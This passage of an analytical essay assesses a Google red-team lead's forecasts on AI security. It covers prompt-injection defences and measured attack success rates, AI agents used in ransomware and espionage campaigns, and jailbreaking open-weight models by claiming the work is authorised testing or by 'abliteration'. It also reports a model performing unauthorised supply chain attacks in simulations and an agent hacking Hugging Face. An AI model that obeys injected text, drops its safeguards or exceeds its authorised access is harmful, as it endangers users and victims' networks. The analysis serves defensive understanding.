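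These measures work much better against some attacks than others. Access control would have stopped the student who retrained the essay grader, and it makes a model harder to steal. It does little about poisoned web pages, which anyone can publish. Prompt injection is harder still to prevent, because an assistant that summarises email has to read what strangers send. Fabian and Crisp recommended several layers of defence here and admitted that some attacks "may not have simple fixes".

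At DEF CON a month later, Brunner and colleagues said prompt injection reminded them of SQL injection in the early 2000s. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He points out that developers can make a database treat a visitor's text strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

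The comparison with SQL injection is more useful for understanding how the problem arose than for fixing it. Brunner and colleagues made it because companies were "integrating LLMs into everything", and David C fears this will cause a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection.

The industry has since become blunter about the lack of a fix. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google's Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem you solve and move on from.

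The Gemini tests show that layering defences helps, but only to a point. Shi and colleagues tried eight defences against three methods of attack. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack tailored to the defence did at least as well as one that ignored it. The most effective defence was a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% on the specially trained Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, so a product can't always use such a warning.

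The same tests support the advice to attack old targets again. A set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have overestimated how much safer the new model was.

Other models are vulnerable too. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and had to hide each attack from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than those in the Gemini tests, partly because they count every attempt and not just the best wording found. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked, though, which real attackers rarely can. Even at a 0.5% success rate, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker can easily try again.

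In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, the average attack success rate was 19.6%, but it varied widely between models. Only 8.4% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of normal tasks it completed fell from 75% to 52.6% under attack. An injection can evidently do damage even when the model doesn't follow it. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

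Since some attacks will succeed, David C and OpenAI both recommend limiting the damage. David C favours a rule that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds he can give because he will sometimes believe a liar. ChatGPT may ask the user before sending information from a conversation to a third party, and Gavish lists similar confirmations among Google's defences. The 2023 report's lessons don't include limits on what a deceived model can do, although such limits follow naturally from Fabian's later view that the danger comes from the power to act.

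### Three levels of threat

The DEF CON slides sort threats into three levels by who causes the harm. At the first, the model itself is misaligned (it doesn't behave as its developers or users intended). At the second, which Brunner and colleagues call "1v1", the user is the attacker, for example someone who jailbreaks a model (gets it to break its rules) or tries to steal it. At the third, which they call a "free for all", an outsider compromises the model and uses it against the user. Their examples of this include stolen user data, manipulation by advertisers and networks of hijacked agents under remote control. They expected attacks to shift from the second level to the third.

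The talk had four authors, and the slides don't show who devised the levels, so the levels can't be credited to Fabian alone. The first level is narrower than the word "misaligned" may suggest. Its examples are bias, misinformation, hallucinations, a model that threatens its user, and poisoning, which does involve an attacker. They don't include a model that pursues its own aims.

In his public work, Fabian discusses security against human attackers and says little about models with aims of their own. Even when he wrote about autonomous attacks in August 2026, he described agents acting "on behalf of threat actors". Shi and colleagues, also at Google, write that in the worst case the adversary could be the model itself, though their tests involve only outside attackers.

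### The case for sharing findings

Fabian argues that no company can secure AI by itself. In Bern, he said the technology is at a very early stage and that he "would not trust any one company" to find a perfect solution to so many problems. He wants industry, governments and universities to work out together which attacks are possible and how to stop them. The DEF CON slides suggest ways to involve outsiders, for example by rewarding people who report flaws or bias. Google pays outside researchers for new attacks on its AI products, and Gavish says it adds them to the same catalogue as the attacks its own red teams discover.

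Much of the research that tests his views came out of this kind of cooperation. Souly and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners. They do not name Google, whose model did worst in the competition.

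Researchers can also share attacks without publishing all of them. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set to the British and American government institutes and offered each company the attacks on its own models. They publicly released only 95, all against an open-weight model, and none of those worked on the closed models they tested.

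## What does he expect from attackers who use AI agents?

Fabian expects criminals who attack in bulk to adopt AI agents eagerly, and spies to be more cautious. He argues in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, his post of 13 August 2026, that the number of people in a hacking group used to limit how many targets it could attack. Agents loosen that limit, so attackers' interest in them depends on how much they would gain from attacking more targets.

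Fabian expects that ransomware gangs would gain a great deal from AI agents, as would initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access to other criminals. Both depend on attacking many targets, so they lose little if an agent botches some of its attacks. A highly targeted attacker may have expensive tools and access that was hard to get, and an unpredictable agent could attract enough attention that the attacker loses both.

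Fabian thinks agents make attacks more sophisticated, more numerous and faster. Less skilled attackers can get zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and methods that only elite groups used to have. A few people can run many attacks at once. An agent that reads a company's internal documentation finds its way around so quickly that it may reach its goal before an analyst looks at the alert.

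He admitted that there was little concrete intelligence on what attackers were building, so he was extrapolating for much of this. Investigators have since published much more.

### Have spies held back?

Fabian's claim about targeted attackers has held up worst, and there was already a counterexample when he made it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a state-linked espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation. The attackers' system, built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, broke a strategy into small steps, gave them to specialised sub-agents and adapted the plan as it went. The security company Bricklayer describes the model as the operator and the humans as the strategists. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* dates the campaign's detection to September 2025, eleven months before Fabian's post.

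Zorz (2026) describes a later case in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, a free framework for penetration testing with AI, against at least 19 organisations. Cairn gives a model a goal, adds the result of each step to a list of established facts, and has the model consult that list before choosing the next step. The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, and they broke into or took data from 10 of the organisations.

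Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China. Their targets fit that conclusion. Seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence, and four in human rights and civil society. In October, *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) described another spying operation, which combined AI with custom malware.

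In his own post, Fabian predicts that AI will make attack tools so cheap that attackers care less about losing them. This might make spies less cautious. A spy who uses Cairn can still lose his access to a victim, but he no longer risks losing expensive tools, which removes one of his two reasons for holding back.

The other half is sound, because agents do expose their owners. In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. It found vulnerable targets and started attacks on its own, although the confirmed damage came from exploits he ran by hand. It also accidentally started a file server in its home directory, so investigators could read his configuration files and instructions, IT Brew reported.

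Spies who use an AI company's model also risk being watched by the company, which is how the 2025 campaign came to light. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, cyberwarrior76 reports that the North Korean state group Kimsuky had installed three programs for running language models on its own server, along with a kit for building agents. The security company Genians published the evidence four days before Fabian's post. However, a group may build agents without trusting one to carry out an attack.

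The evidence counts against Fabian's claim as a general rule. The claim may still hold for the most careful groups, because investigators mostly find the careless ones. If a group keeps agents out of its best operations, investigators will find no agents in them.

### Criminals, scale and speed

His view of criminals has held up much better. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents did about two weeks' work in less than 10 hours. The agents mapped the company's network, searched its code for passwords and access tokens, and used them to take over the system that stored its master credentials. They also wrote an 80-page audit of the company's security for the attacker, who still set the goals and made the important decisions. According to ITPro, a Google report from September 2026 describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written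 instructions to plan and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what the company's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. They call the system exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compares the code of widely used software before and after each security patch. It works out from the difference which flaw the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Most of the known victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

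Google did not name the group, but attacking whoever has been slow to update suits attackers who want many victims. Only two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Fabian had written in August that defenders had a short window before attackers put their own agents fully to use, and it may have been shorter than he hoped.

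The claim about scale is well supported. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran the whole Cairn campaign, which targeted 19 organisations within two weeks.

Attacks are also getting faster, but there is less evidence that agents finish before an analyst reads the alert. The ransomware attack left defenders most of a working day, and the Cairn operations took from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. In the closest case, a campaign that probably used AI to write its exploits, one intruder gained control of a whole network within minutes of getting in. None of these accounts compares the time of the attack with the time of the first alert, as testing Fabian's claim would require.

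### Are attacks becoming more sophisticated?

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That fits Fabian's claim, but the count doesn't show whether less skilled attackers were responsible. His own evidence is a rise in reports to bug bounty programmes, which shows that flaws have become easier to find for people who report them.

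Most of the documented attacks were not very sophisticated. The Cairn attackers relied on weak passwords and old, familiar flaws, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of exploitation but not its complexity. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found agents using standard tools. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work.

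The best models can do much more than this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had the network's security design reviewed and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI reports the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

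AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no defenders were watching. The test therefore shows that an agent can get through a hardened network on its own, but not that it can do so unnoticed. Fabian's claim about sophistication is plausible as a forecast, but attacks by ordinary criminals don't yet support it.

### Five predictions

Fabian also made five more specific predictions:

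- Agents will run patient phishing campaigns, gaining a target's trust over time before they strike.
- Attackers will automate whole chains of attack, with AI models on the compromised machines themselves guiding lateral movement.
- Supply chain attacks, which corrupt software that others depend on, will become cheaper.
- Custom attack tools will become disposable.
- Agents will find and exploit weak passwords, stored credentials and excessive permissions at machine speed.

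The last of these already has the most support. At a standards body, the Cairn attackers tried common passwords on many accounts and got dozens of valid logins. The ransomware agents found passwords and tokens that programmers had left in the company's code.

Attackers have also automated attack chains, but there is no evidence that they run models on victims' machines. The ransomware attacker avoided suspicious traffic another way, by stealing the keys to the victim's cloud AI services. Using those services hid his agents' requests among the company's own and left the victim to pay for them.

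Free tools have made attackers' equipment easier to replace, as Fabian expected. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises companies on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks, which automate much of an intrusion. ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI found copies and a paid edition still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). An attacker who can download a replacement has less reason to protect his tools, but these tools are shared and Fabian was writing about custom ones.

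Patient phishing by agents is only partly documented. In February 2026 Google described groups that used AI to research targets and build rapport with them. Google's November report also described a platform that a contractor was building to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. The platform was meant for influence operations, but it supports Fabian's point that faking people has become cheap. There is still no public case of an agent that befriended someone for weeks and then attacked, all on its own.

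There is little evidence that supply chain attacks now take less effort. Fabian's example of a laborious one is the backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, which took great human effort and patience. The ransomware attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems, but the company's rules for changing code stopped him. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This suggests that models are capable of such attacks, but it doesn't show how much effort a criminal would need to carry one out.

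### When will open-weight models catch up?

In his one forecast with a deadline, Fabian expected that within 6 to 12 months (between mid-February and mid-August 2027), open-weight models would match the hacking abilities that frontier models had when he made the forecast. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, for example by "abliteration", which removes its tendency to refuse requests. Once open-weight models catch up, the safeguards that AI companies put on their own models would no longer keep these abilities from criminals.

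The period the forecast covers hasn't started, so it can't be judged yet, but it looks reasonable given how far open-weight models have trailed the frontier in the past. In 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and it later measured a narrower gap. With a 10-month lag, open-weight models would match the frontier models of August 2026 by June 2027.

Frontier models have since made larger jumps, and AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar ones. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

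It is also unclear which models Fabian meant. In August 2026 OpenAI was already testing GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model so capable that the company could not rule out its highest category of cyber risk. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on finding and exploiting flaws in real systems, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fabian meant models the public could use, his forecast is much easier to meet.

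Criminals and spies don't need to wait for either level. All 25 Cairn operations ran on open-weight models, DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM. The attackers didn't have to remove any safeguards. They told the models the work was authorised security testing, and neither model refused.

### Two advantages for defenders

Fabian sees two advantages for defenders, each with a condition. They know their own network, but they have to turn that knowledge into monitoring before an intruder maps the network. They can also use every AI tool an attacker has, but they have to start using agents before the attackers do.

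His own argument weakens the first advantage. He writes that keeping a network's design secret offers little protection now that agents can read its documentation, and that everything a company sets up to help its own agents also helps an intruder's. In the ransomware case, the agents mapped the network themselves. Defenders still decide what to lock and what to watch, though, which helped when the company's rules stopped the planted backdoors. Agents also leave recognisable traces, such as structured notes they pass to each other and sudden bursts of requests. Google says these traces make autonomous attacks easier to detect for now.

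Using AI tools before attackers do may not be enough. In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits, which defenders could use to test their own systems. Three days later, a new campaign still hit hundreds of organisations, which had been warned but evidently had not all acted.

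Two weeks after Fabian's post, Unit 42 warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Unit 42's parent company sells security products, so it has a reason to issue such warnings. But the cases so far support Unit 42's view more than Fabian's, though nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

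### A red team's own agent

Fabian wants blue teams to determine whether they can tell an attacker's agents from the ones their own employees use, whether they detect intrusions close enough to real time, and whether their countermeasures wait for a human to act.

The ransomware case shows why these matter. The attacker used the company's own AI services, which made his agents hard to tell from legitimate ones. Unit 42 afterwards advised revoking credentials and isolating accounts automatically and all at once. Employees' agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in the summer of 2026.

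To find the answers, Fabian proposes that red teams build an agent that attacks the way real attackers' agents do. A team can build it gradually, first automating one part of an ordinary exercise, such as reconnaissance or lateral movement, and keeping the result as a module. Each new exercise adds or improves a module. An orchestrator, a program that coordinates the modules, can then run a whole attack. Fabian thinks a handful of exercises would be enough to build a robust system.

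Google had already begun to move in this direction. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote that the company was putting a lot of effort into using AI for red teaming, partly because real attackers were using AI too. The approach is feasible, since Cairn began as a tool for testers. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) configured agents to imitate five known hacking groups, to find out whether investigators could still identify attackers by their characteristic methods. But there is no evidence yet that practising against such an agent makes a blue team better at stopping real attackers.

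The post also leaves out how to control the agent. Fabian thinks spies should worry that an unpredictable agent will do something they didn't intend, and a red team working on live systems has the same problem. Google's rules of engagement, for example, bar its hackers from real customer data. A human can stop before breaking that rule, but an agent works so fast that it may break it before anyone notices.
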